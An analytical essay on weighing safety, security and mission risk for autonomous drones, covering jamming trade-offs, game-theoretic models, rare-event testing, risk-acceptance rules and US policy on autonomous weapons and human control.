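Suppose drones carry blood to field hospitals in a region where somebody jams radio links. Design A needs its control link, because a pilot checks the landing site, and it turns back when jamming cuts the link. Design B has no pilot and carries on alone. Let *p* be the chance of jamming on a flight, and *e*_A and *e*_B the chances that each design seriously injures a bystander. A failed delivery causes a loss *L*_m and an injury causes a loss *L*_h. If only jamming makes deliveries fail, the expected losses per flight are

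A: *p* × *L*_m + *e*_A × *L*_h

B: *e*_B × *L*_h.

The two are equal when the chance of jamming is

*p** = (*e*_B − *e*_A) × *L*_h / *L*_m.

Above this break-even point B is the better design, and below it A is.

Let *e*_B be 0.001 and *e*_A be 0.0001, with a failed delivery counted as 1. An *L*_h of 100 then means the operator considers one injury as bad as 100 failed deliveries. If jammers are active on 60% of flights, the results are as follows.

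| | *L*_h = 100 | *L*_h = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with A | 0.6 + 0.01 = 0.61 | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 |
| Expected loss with B | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Break-even chance of jamming | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Better design | B | A |

Two people who agree on every fact about the drones and the jammers can therefore choose different designs. But they don't need an exact value for *L*_h. At this level of jamming, the better design changes when *L*_h passes 0.6 / 0.0009, or about 667, so they only have to decide whether an injury is worse than 667 failed deliveries.

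Sometimes the two losses are easier to compare. If one failed delivery in ten seriously harms a patient, and the operator gives patients and bystanders equal weight, *L*_h is only 10 and the break-even point falls to 0.009. B is then better almost anywhere jamming occurs. Some people would reject the equal weights, because patients benefit from the flights and bystanders never agreed to any risk.

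Safety engineers often set a maximum rate for each kind of failure instead of stating such a ratio. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) does this for a group of search-and-rescue drones. It allows a failed search once in 1,000 hours, loss of the control link once in 100,000, an uncontrolled crash of one drone once in 10 million, and unauthorised control of the swarm once in a billion. If the permitted rate is inversely proportional to how bad the event is, a crash is as bad as 10,000 failed missions. With that ratio, the blood drones' break-even point would be 9. Because no probability can exceed 1, the operator should choose A even if jammers stopped every flight, which amounts to not flying there at all. The rates come from civil aviation and were not meant to measure how bad one failure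 is relative to another, but anyone who applies them to a drone in a war zone adopts something like this ratio.

Giacomossi and colleagues then calculate whether their design could meet the crash target. They assume that a flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours, and find that a separate monitor would have to catch more than 99.91% of those failures. They make no such calculation for unauthorised control. They specify authenticated encryption to prevent it, but their model does not include the chance that an attacker gets past the encryption.

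### Jammers respond to the design

The break-even formula assumes that *p* does not depend on whether the operator flies A or B, but an attacker can decide when to jam based on that choice. Suppose that the attacker gains 1 from a failed delivery and loses 0.2 by jamming a flight. If the operator flies only A, the attacker jams every flight. If the operator flies only B, jamming achieves nothing and the attacker stops. An operator who then measures *p* will find that it is zero and switch to A because it now seems better, and the attacker will start jamming again. In Ukraine, likewise, the amount of jamming depends partly on how many drones still need a link.

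Game theory deals with choices of this kind, where each side's best move depends on the other's. In a Stackelberg game, one side (the leader) commits itself first, and the other (the follower) observes this and responds. Let the operator lead by sending A on a random share *a* of flights. If the attacker cannot tell the designs apart, jamming a flight brings in *a* on average and costs 0.2, so it doesn't pay while *a* is below 20%. With *a* just under that and *L*_h at 100, the operator's expected loss is about

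0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.082,

compared with 0.1 for a fleet made up only of B. The mixture is 18% better than either design could manage alone against this attacker.

In practice the attacker could probably tell them apart, because A transmits video and B is silent. B would need a dummy transmitter. The operator also has to guess the attacker's costs, and the attacker may have other options. If decoys at the landing site doubled B's chance of injuring someone to 0.002, the break-even point would rise from 0.09 to 0.19.

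The attacker can also be the leader. Sanjab, Saad and Başar (2019), in *A Game of Drones*, model a delivery drone that flies past "danger points", such as tall buildings, from which somebody could shoot it down or hijack it. The attacker picks a point, and the operator then picks a route. After a successful attack the operator has to send another drone from the start. If the attack works with probability *p*, the expected delivery time on a route past the attacker is

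*p*/(1 − *p*) × (time to reach the attacker + time to prepare a new drone) + time for the whole route.

In one example, the direct route takes 20 minutes, the attacker is halfway along it, and a replacement robot takes 10 minutes to prepare. If half of all attacks succeed, an average of one robot is lost before another gets through, so the expected time is 1 × (10 + 10) + 20 = 40 minutes, and a safe detour of 30 minutes is better. If only a fifth succeed, the direct route averages 25 minutes and the operator should accept the risk. An attacker whose position is predictable can therefore cause no more delay than the extra time the detour takes, and may do better by choosing among several points at random.

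Sanjab and colleagues also modeled both sides as misjudging probabilities and measuring delays against a target time, as people tend to do in experiments on risky choices. They tested this in simulations, not with real operators, and found that it mostly hurt the operator, whose deliveries took longer on average than the target time.

Researchers have applied such games widely. The survey *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (2025) describes Stackelberg models in which drones choose how to communicate or where to fly while a jammer interferes. Games have also been used to plan patrols for robots that guard a site, since intruders can easily learn and avoid a fixed route. *Patrol Security Game* (2024) lets the intruder choose when, where and for how long to attack, and looks for patrol schedules that are hard to predict and keep the intruder's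 best expected reward low. But a game's usefulness depends on how well it models the attacker, and *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025) found very few models of intelligent attackers for testing teams of patrol robots.

### Pareto fronts

Designers can also postpone the choice of *L*_h by listing every design that might be best for somebody. One design dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The designs that no other design dominates form the Pareto front. Suppose the blood drone has two more variants. C keeps flying without a link only along routes that staff have checked that day, and D does so only in daylight.

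| Design | Chance of a failed delivery | Chance of an injury | Best when *L*_h is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.0001 | above 1,333 |
| B | 0 | 0.001 | below 333 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.0004 | between 333 and 1,333 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.0005 | never |

D fails more often than C and injures more people, so the operator can rule out D without deciding how bad an injury is. The first two columns don't help the operator choose among the other three.

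In *Evolutionary Biparty Multiobjective UAV Path Planning*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) shorten the list by giving two departments a say over a drone's route through a city. In their small example, an efficiency department scores each route on job quality and time, and a safety department scores it on deaths and noise. Lower scores are better on all four measures.

| Route | Job quality | Time | Risk of death | Noise |
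|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Comparing the routes on all four scores rules out only route 5. But on the safety department's two scores, route 2 beats route 3, and on the efficiency department's scores, route 2 beats route 4. Routes 1 and 2 are the only ones that neither department would rule out. The method discards route 4, which has the lowest risk of death, because the efficiency department can object to it. Giving each department a veto is itself a decision about how much safety counts. The departments still have to choose between routes 1 and 2.

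That model does not include an attacker, since it calculates the chance of a crash from the reliability of the drone's own hardware and software. Pareto analysis of safety and security together is recent. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) found none among the methods it reviewed. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024) has since provided one in *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes*. The method uses an attack–fault tree to calculate which combinations of reliability and cost to the attacker are on the Pareto front. Its test case was an oil pipeline, not a robot.

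Occasionally a front nearly settles the question. *A Mission Engineering Framework for Uncrewed Aerial Vehicle Design in GNSS-Denied Environments* (2026) plotted cost against accuracy for drones that have to locate two kinds of target without satellite navigation. For one kind, even the cheapest designs were accurate to within a metre, so a buyer interested only in that kind has little reason to pay more.

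### Two published calculations

In *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems*, Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues (2026) calculated how many drones an operator should risk to photograph a whole area without radio contact, when the pictures count only if a drone brings them back. The US Army Corps of Engineers supported the work. The researchers made an artificial map in which each square has its own chance of disabling a drone, and found nine points from which the drones could see the whole area.

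They compared three plans. In the "efficient" plan, the drones divide the nine points among themselves, so every drone has to return. With three drones, the chances of return are 73%, 96% and 97%, so the mission succeeds 68% of the time. Adding drones lowers the chance of success because each additional drone must also return. In the "robust" plan, every drone visits all nine points by a different route, and only one has to return. Each drone has about a 71% chance of returning, but the mission succeeds 97.6% of the time with three drones and 99.3% with four. The "resilient" plan starts like the efficient one, then sends the surviving drones out again to cover the parts that were missed. It succeeds about as often as the robust plan and loses fewer drones, but it takes longer and gives an opponent time to prepare for the second wave.

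Gaiewski and colleagues tested how much these results depend on the map by shifting each square's risk at random by up to two percentage points. The robust plan then needed five or six drones instead of four to stay above 99%. The test was somewhat harsh, because many squares were already near the minimum risk of 0.1%, so the shifts could raise their risk much more than lower it. Even so, two percentage points is a small error for a map of enemy defences.

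The calculation includes success and lost drones, but not what an enemy could learn from a wreck. In the robust plan, each drone knows all nine points, and the published figures imply a 75% chance that at least one of the four drones fails to return. The plan that is best at returning pictures may therefore also be the most likely to reveal what the operator is looking for. Gaiewski and colleagues mention the danger of captured data and suggest encryption as future work. They also acknowledge that an enemy could watch the routes and react, but their model keeps the risks fixed.

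A trade-off between security and time is easier to calculate. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) studies an emergency vehicle that requests a green light. Before the roadside computer can grant the request, it needs recent proof that nobody has tampered with its own software. A vehicle 100 metres away at 20 metres per second leaves at most 5 seconds for the decision, and the researchers chose to reject any proof older than the time available. If the computer renewed its proof every 10 seconds, it would refuse about half of such requests even though its software was intact.

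The researchers simulated the vehicle but used real security hardware. A model that ignored the security check accepted every combination of distance, speed and age of proof they considered. With the measured delays included, about three quarters were still accepted, and all the refusals were due to old proof rather than slow decisions. Changing the interval between proofs within its permitted range had about as much effect as making the decisions five times slower. Operators can use this result immediately, because they can change the interval without buying anything. The result depends on the rule about old proof, however, and Nikou and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed age limit would be equally legitimate.

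### What testing can establish

All these calculations depend on probabilities, and the probabilities of rare events are hard to measure. If the blood drone's true value of *e*_B were 0.0002 instead of 0.001, its break-even point at *L*_h = 1,000 would be 0.1 instead of 0.9, and B would become the better choice at 60% jamming. The operator might hope to estimate *e*_B from the drone's flight records.

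Suppose B makes *n* flights without injuring anyone. If the chance of an injury is *e* on each flight, this happens with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The largest *e* that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%, which gives

*e* ≈ 3/*n*.

It therefore takes about 3,000 flights without an injury to show that *e*_B is below 0.001, and 15,000 to show that it is below 0.0002. To demonstrate Giacomossi and colleagues' limit of one in a billion hours, a swarm would have to fly for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

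Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive

3 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. At the time this seemed out of reach, since 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed more than 12 years.

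Waymo's cars have now nearly covered that distance, having driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of all human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison from federal crash reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

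| Source | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| | | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| | | Any airbag deployed | 82% fewer |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Serious enough for a person to report to the police | 68% fewer |
| | | Any injury | 81% fewer |

The first row amounts to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Chance cannot explain such a gap, even with so few crashes. Given three observed crashes, the true rate is unlikely to be above 0.03 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers.

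The IIHS results vary more between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the rate for human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The researchers had to judge whether an ordinary driver would have reported each of the 736 incidents, and they kept 22% of them. They could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies do not publish their driverless mileage. Still, the two sources agree closely on injuries, and together they are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer accidents than human drivers do on the streets where the cars operate.

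Waymo's figures do not yet settle the question about deaths that Kalra and Paddock asked. At the 2016 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a count of one or two would prove little. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. The total also combines many versions of the software and leaves out freeways. Strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever a company changes its software, although nobody would discard all the earlier evidence after a small update.

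Miles driven are the wrong unit for estimating the risk of attacks. The rule of 3/*n* assumes that each trial has the same chance of going wrong and that one failure doesn't make others more likely. Both assumptions are roughly true of collisions but not of attacks, because one flaw in shared software can affect the whole fleet at once. If there were a 1% chance each year of an attack that causes 1,000 serious crashes, the average would be ten serious crashes a year, enough to cancel much of the benefit of a fleet like Waymo's. Yet the chance of seeing no such attack for ten years would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, however many miles the cars drove.

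### Rules for accepting a risk

Even with perfect probabilities, somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable. Under the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, operators must make every improvement unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a better camera would halve the blood drone's *e*_B to 0.0005 and cost a tenth as much per flight as a failed delivery. With *L*_h at 100, it would prevent a loss of 0.05 at a cost of 0.1. The camera would fail a simple cost-benefit test, but a regulator who takes "grossly" to mean at least three times the benefit would require it. The rule therefore favours safety, but how much depends on how the regulator interprets "grossly".

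The break-even formula also leaves open who should benefit from an improvement. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, point out that there is little official guidance outside the nuclear industry on how to balance one risk against another. If B's risk of 0.001 consists of 0.0008 for people at the landing site and 0.0002 for people under the route, and the engineers can remove 0.0002 in total, Menon and Alexander's "fairness in improvement" gives both groups the same reduction, to 0.0007 and 0.0001. "Fairness in outcome" reduces the larger risk first, leaving 0.0006 and 0.0002. The total is 0.0008 either way, so the formula gives the same result for both.

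Menon and Alexander argue that designers who move risk from some people to others must justify it explicitly, even if total risk falls, and that it matters whether the people who take on the risk consented to it. Hospital staff at the landing site presumably know about the drones, while people under the route may not. The same argument applies to one of the possible trades Menon and Alexander list, in which a designer accepts more accidents in return for better security.

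A simpler rule, called positive risk balance, is that a machine passes if it causes less harm overall than the people it replaces. A German government commission on automated driving proposed it in 2017, along with several other conditions. If a human courier's chance of seriously injuring somebody were 0.002 per trip, all four blood drones would pass, including D, which is worse than C in every way. So the rule can justify replacing the courier with a drone, but it is little help in choosing which drone to use.

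Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a better average safety record isn't enough. They imagine driverless cars that halve all road deaths but double the deaths of pedestrians. If 100 people died before, 20 of them pedestrians, 50 would die now, 40 of them pedestrians. This passes the test of positive risk balance, but many people would find it unacceptable. They also consider a car that rolls through stop signs when the junction looks clear. Even if a study found that this prevented rear-end collisions, the company would have programmed its cars to break the law. Crash statistics also leave out some harm, such as the 74 incidents of robotaxi interference that San Francisco's fire department reported.

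Koopman and Widen therefore want to define safety as meeting a set of constraints. A better average can be one of them, alongside limits on the risk to particular groups and on patterns of harm. Their constraints explicitly cover losses that occur together, so their approach suits attacks on whole fleets better than an average does. For example, a regulator could require that no single break-in reach more than ten drones, without estimating how likely a break-in is.

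The main argument against strict constraints is that delay also causes harm. Waymo cites another RAND study, which found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly better than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. Koopman and Widen could reply that saving passengers doesn't entitle a company to endanger pedestrians. Both arguments have merit, and a reasonable compromise is to use constraints to exclude outcomes the public would reject however good the average result, then choose among the remaining designs by expected loss. A limit of 0.0005 injuries per flight excludes B, and at 60% jamming C is the best remaining design unless an injury is worse than 1,333 failed deliveries. A limit of 0.001 would allow B. Koopman and Widen leave the choice of such figures to the stakeholders, who in this case include the patients waiting for blood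 and the people under the route.

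## How do armed forces set the limits on autonomy?

Military rules mostly set out who must approve a weapon and what testers must check first, and rarely contain a figure like 0.0005 injuries per flight. The best-documented example is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It makes one senior official responsible for work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but contains no thresholds itself. It asks designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than to the lowest possible level, and adds that this doesn't mean never attacking anything.

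### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

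The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may choose the target long before impact. A missile that finds its target only after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that its seeker will detect only the chosen target. The Russian drones that selected an object to hit at a petrol station are harder to classify. They were semi-autonomous if the operator had chosen the station as the target, but autonomous if the operator had only set the area for them to search.

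A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but every tank of a certain model does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one. If the tanks can drive in any direction at speed *v*, then after time *t* they are somewhere in an area of

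π × (*v* × *t*)².

At 30 km/h, this area is about 20 km² after five minutes and 314 km² after 20 minutes. The larger the area, the more likely the drones are to meet something the operator never considered, such as a tank from another unit or a tractor.

Some weapons could work in more than one category. Just Security cites the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each attack. If only a software setting and a procedure keep a weapon semi-autonomous, a commander under pressure can change both, and a hacker may be able to change the setting.

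CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that collects sensor data and assigns targets to many drones, because people still tend to think the directive is about the drone or missile. Security is a good reason to agree, since an intruder could misdirect all the drones by corrupting that software, but only one by corrupting a single drone's own software.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

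The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over a weapon's use of force. It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. A ship's crew has no time to approve each shot from a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, but the captain can judge in advance when to switch it on. The operator of a drone that searches for vehicles near a town may have plenty of time to approve each strike.

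The directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack. It contains a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets, which would be pointless if it did. However, a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop (2026), so outsiders can't tell how much judgement the reviewers consider appropriate. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but one project is for armed autonomous jet skis that could eventually become one.

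Britain might accept an autonomous weapon that American reviewers approved because of its tight limits, although British policy looks stricter. The British Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", whereas the American directive would require a review of such a weapon. But the British policy also accepts that people can exercise control in advance, by setting the limits within which a weapon operates, since live supervision could be too slow to protect a warship from fast missiles.

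### The senior review and its exemptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them, though several kinds are exempt. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgement, that its design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have examined it.

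| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, aimed only at equipment | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, aimed only at equipment | No |
| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it | No |
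| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |

The exemptions for defensive weapons make sense because these weapons have to react in seconds and an incoming missile has nobody on board. But aircraft also count as equipment, and they usually carry people. A Patriot battery guarding troops would probably qualify for an exemption, and Patriots shot down two friendly jets in 2003.

The reviewers can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in cases of urgent military need. An approved weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, mission, targets, surroundings or the enemy's expected countermeasures change "substantially". If officials count small changes as substantial, software updates will wait for months while the enemy adapts, but if they exempt small changes, a long series of them could substantially alter an approved weapon without a new review.

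### Testing, tampering and lost links

Testers must try each weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for unexpected behaviour, and attack the weapon's software. Before the weapon is fielded, reviewers also want proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Once it is in service, testers check that each change has not weakened its critical safety features. Quick changes conflict with thorough testing, much as they did when the warehouse robot needed an urgent security patch. The directive partly addresses this conflict by calling for automated tests where feasible.

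Under the directive, protection against tampering must match the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference could cause. The directive leaves the technical details to other Pentagon standards, but requires weapons that use AI to withstand spoofing and attempts to deceive their learned models.

The current text has no separate rule for a weapon that loses its control link. The 2012 version said that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select new targets after losing contact. Much of that rule still applies indirectly. A drone that starts to choose targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it no longer qualifies for the semi-autonomous exemption. The current text also lists jamming and poor communications among the causes of failure that designers must guard against. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area must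 either break it off or ask its operator for instructions, and if jamming prevents it from asking, it must break off the attack.

### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. As of early December no revised version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy.

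NSPM-11 also directs the armed forces to adopt AI faster, and DefenseScoop reports that it reverses several of the previous administration's oversight requirements. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or leaves commanders less room for judgement. Michael Horowitz, who led the previous update, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons but would like Congress to write the human role into law.

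The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to do so in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) summarises the text. It would turn the review process into law, and require autonomous weapons to have:

- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to monitor the weapon;
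- a way to intervene or terminate;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be the most useful provision, since near misses are much more common than disasters and reveal many of the same faults. Collecting the records is difficult, however, because a drone that stores them on board may destroy them on impact or leave them for the enemy to find, and one that transmits them gives away its position.

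The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, but its bill would forbid letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. NOTUS reports that the bill would also bar the military from using AI to track people or groups in the United States whom the constitution protects, or to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, though it doesn't define that judgement.

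Senate Democrats then blocked the bill in July because of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said the defence bill had "come together" and could pass as part of a year-end package (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The text was not yet public, so it was unclear whether the rules on autonomy would survive.

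The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and a first working capability by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires a law, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The mission statement focuses on building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. A single command could make it easier to apply one set of safety rules, but it will be under pressure to meet its deadlines.

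### Stopping a weapon under jamming

The Senate's requirement for a way to terminate is hard to meet when a drone works without a communications link. The stop command has to get through enemy jamming, and the enemy must not be able to send one. Authentication protects against forged commands but not against jamming. Read literally, the requirement for manual control would rule out any weapon that stops communicating after launch.

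However, a link for stop commands can be much harder to jam than one for piloting, because it carries so little data. Live video needs roughly a million bits per second, while a stop command with proof of its origin fits into about 200 bits. If the command is sent at 100 bits per second, with the same power and over the same band of frequencies as the video, each bit gets 10,000 times as much energy. Someone who doesn't know the signal's pattern then needs about 10,000 times as much power to jam it as to jam the video.

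Take the drone whose target is 10 km from its pilot, with an equally powerful jammer beside the target. If the video fails once the jamming is as strong as the pilot's signal, the pilot loses it halfway, 5 km from the target. The stop channel fails only when

(*d*₁ / *d*₂)² = 10,000,

which happens about 100 metres from the target. A jammer 100 times as powerful would block it from about 900 metres. Hills and buildings can block it earlier, and the enemy may locate the transmitter. The operator has also lost the video by then, and will not see a bus pull up at the target. The channel is useful mainly for news from elsewhere, such as a ceasefire or friendly troops moving into the area.

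Designers still have to decide what a drone should do when it receives no signal from its operator. If it carries on by default, a jammer can prevent a recall, but if it needs a signal to continue, a jammer can defeat the attack. Three kinds of built-in limit offer a compromise.

| Limit | What the drone does without a link | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry of authority | Breaks off a set time after the last valid message | Jam it until the time runs out |
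| Limits of time and area | Attacks only inside a set area, until a set time | Give it a false position, or put decoys inside the area |
| Self-neutralisation | Makes itself harmless at a set time or after a fault | Set it off early, if it reacts to outside signals |

How long authority should last depends on the width of the jammed zone. At 25 metres per second, the drone covers the last 5 km in 200 seconds, so four minutes of authority is enough. If the enemy widens the zone to 10 km, the drone needs nearly seven minutes. Half an hour of authority would get the drone through almost any jammed zone, but it could fly 45 km in that time with nobody able to recall it. It would be better to send renewals over the narrow stop channel. The drone would then receive them until shortly before the target, and its authority would have to last only seconds without renewal.

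Time limits are easier to protect than area limits. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by perhaps 20 parts per million, or about 0.04 seconds in half an hour, and needs no outside signal that an enemy could falsify. An area limit is only as reliable as the drone's estimate of its position. Neither limit protects a school bus that drives into the permitted area during the permitted time.

Self-neutralisation comes too late to prevent a wrong attack, but it stops a lost weapon from killing someone later. International rules already require it for some landmines. Under a 1996 protocol, at least 90% of anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter outside marked areas must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup may fail in only 1 case in 100. A drone that destroys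 itself in the air can still injure people below, so over a town it would be better for the drone to disarm its warhead and land.

None of these limits is best for every weapon. Far out at sea, where there are few civilian ships, authority that lasts a long time and covers a wide area may be acceptable. Near a town, commanders should accept that some drones will turn back because of jamming.

### Experiment, restrain or prohibit

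CSIS makes a strong case for experimenting now. Russia learns from the drones it sends into Ukraine, and the United States can't match that by deliberating. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because an army that waits may have to field untested weapons in a hurry once a war starts. It wants the experiments done in American training and exercises, where mistakes do less harm.

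Exercises produce evidence slowly. By the rule of 3/*n*, it takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake to show that a drone picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 attacks. At 100 trials a month, that takes two and a half years. An army at war could launch that many drones in weeks, but it learns how often they pick the wrong target only if it finds out what each one hit. Russia may therefore be learning a good deal about getting past jammers but little about how to avoid hitting civilians.

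Arguments for keeping people in control rest on law, escalation and reliability. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) argues that autonomous weapons undermine accountability, because nobody can sensibly hold a machine responsible and a complex system's behaviour may be hard to explain afterwards. Senator Gallego told NOTUS that removing people from these decisions makes it easier to kill, and so easier to go to war. The Office of Senator Gallego also lists a question to Hegseth about enemies who might deliberately cause an incident with an American autonomous weapon so that allies withdraw the use of their bases. An enemy could do that with a well-placed decoy, without hacking anything. A person who doubted the target might prevent such a safety failure from becoming a strategic loss.

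Automation bias weakens the argument from reliability, since a hurried operator may approve the machine's choice without questioning it. It weakens the argument from law less, provided that the commander had enough information and time to be fairly held responsible.

Supporters of a treaty point to the same rivalry as CSIS. If every army has to keep up with its opponents, none can safely hold back alone, even if all of them would prefer that nobody had these weapons. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, duration and area, along with human supervision. The main difficulty is verification. An inspector can count missiles but can't easily tell whether a drone has an autonomous mode, and a software update could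 add one the next day. Wrecks provide some evidence afterwards, as they have in Ukraine.

Countries have discussed such rules since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026. The expert group holding the talks works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, and its mandate ran up to a review conference in November 2026. Just Security wrote in mid-2026 that the talks had made modest progress but had not achieved their main goals, partly because countries disagree about definitions. China, for example, proposed in 2018 to count a weapon as autonomous only if, among other things, nobody can terminate it once it has started. Under that definition, a weapon might escape a ban if it has a stop button, even one that fails once the enemy starts jamming. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166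 to 3 for further talks, but Russia voted against, and a treaty would not bind a country that refused to join.

A ban is most realistic where autonomy offers little benefit and a mistake would be catastrophic, as in the Senate's clause on nuclear weapons. For other weapons, CSIS's experiments are compatible with human control as long as they are confined to exercises. The harder dispute is over how much evidence justifies using a weapon in combat, and this depends on testing.

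### Testing as a bottleneck

The Carnegie Endowment identifies eight bottlenecks that slow the American military's adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as its example. Entrenched habits, slow bureaucracy, a weakened industrial base and technical limits all contribute. An all-out war with an equally strong opponent would lower most of these barriers, but by then it might be too late to make the necessary changes. The United States would still need substitutes for Chinese drone parts and far more factories, and it would have to change how its troops train and fight.

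Carnegie wants the Pentagon to accept more industrial and operational risk, but it treats testing differently from the other obstacles. It recommends modernising tests and oversight, with more simulated attacks, better test sites and clear minimum requirements. Drastically cutting them could endanger soldiers and discourage adoption, because troops won't rely on weapons they don't trust. Fighter pilots were similarly unwilling to rely on automatic collision avoidance if they didn't trust it.

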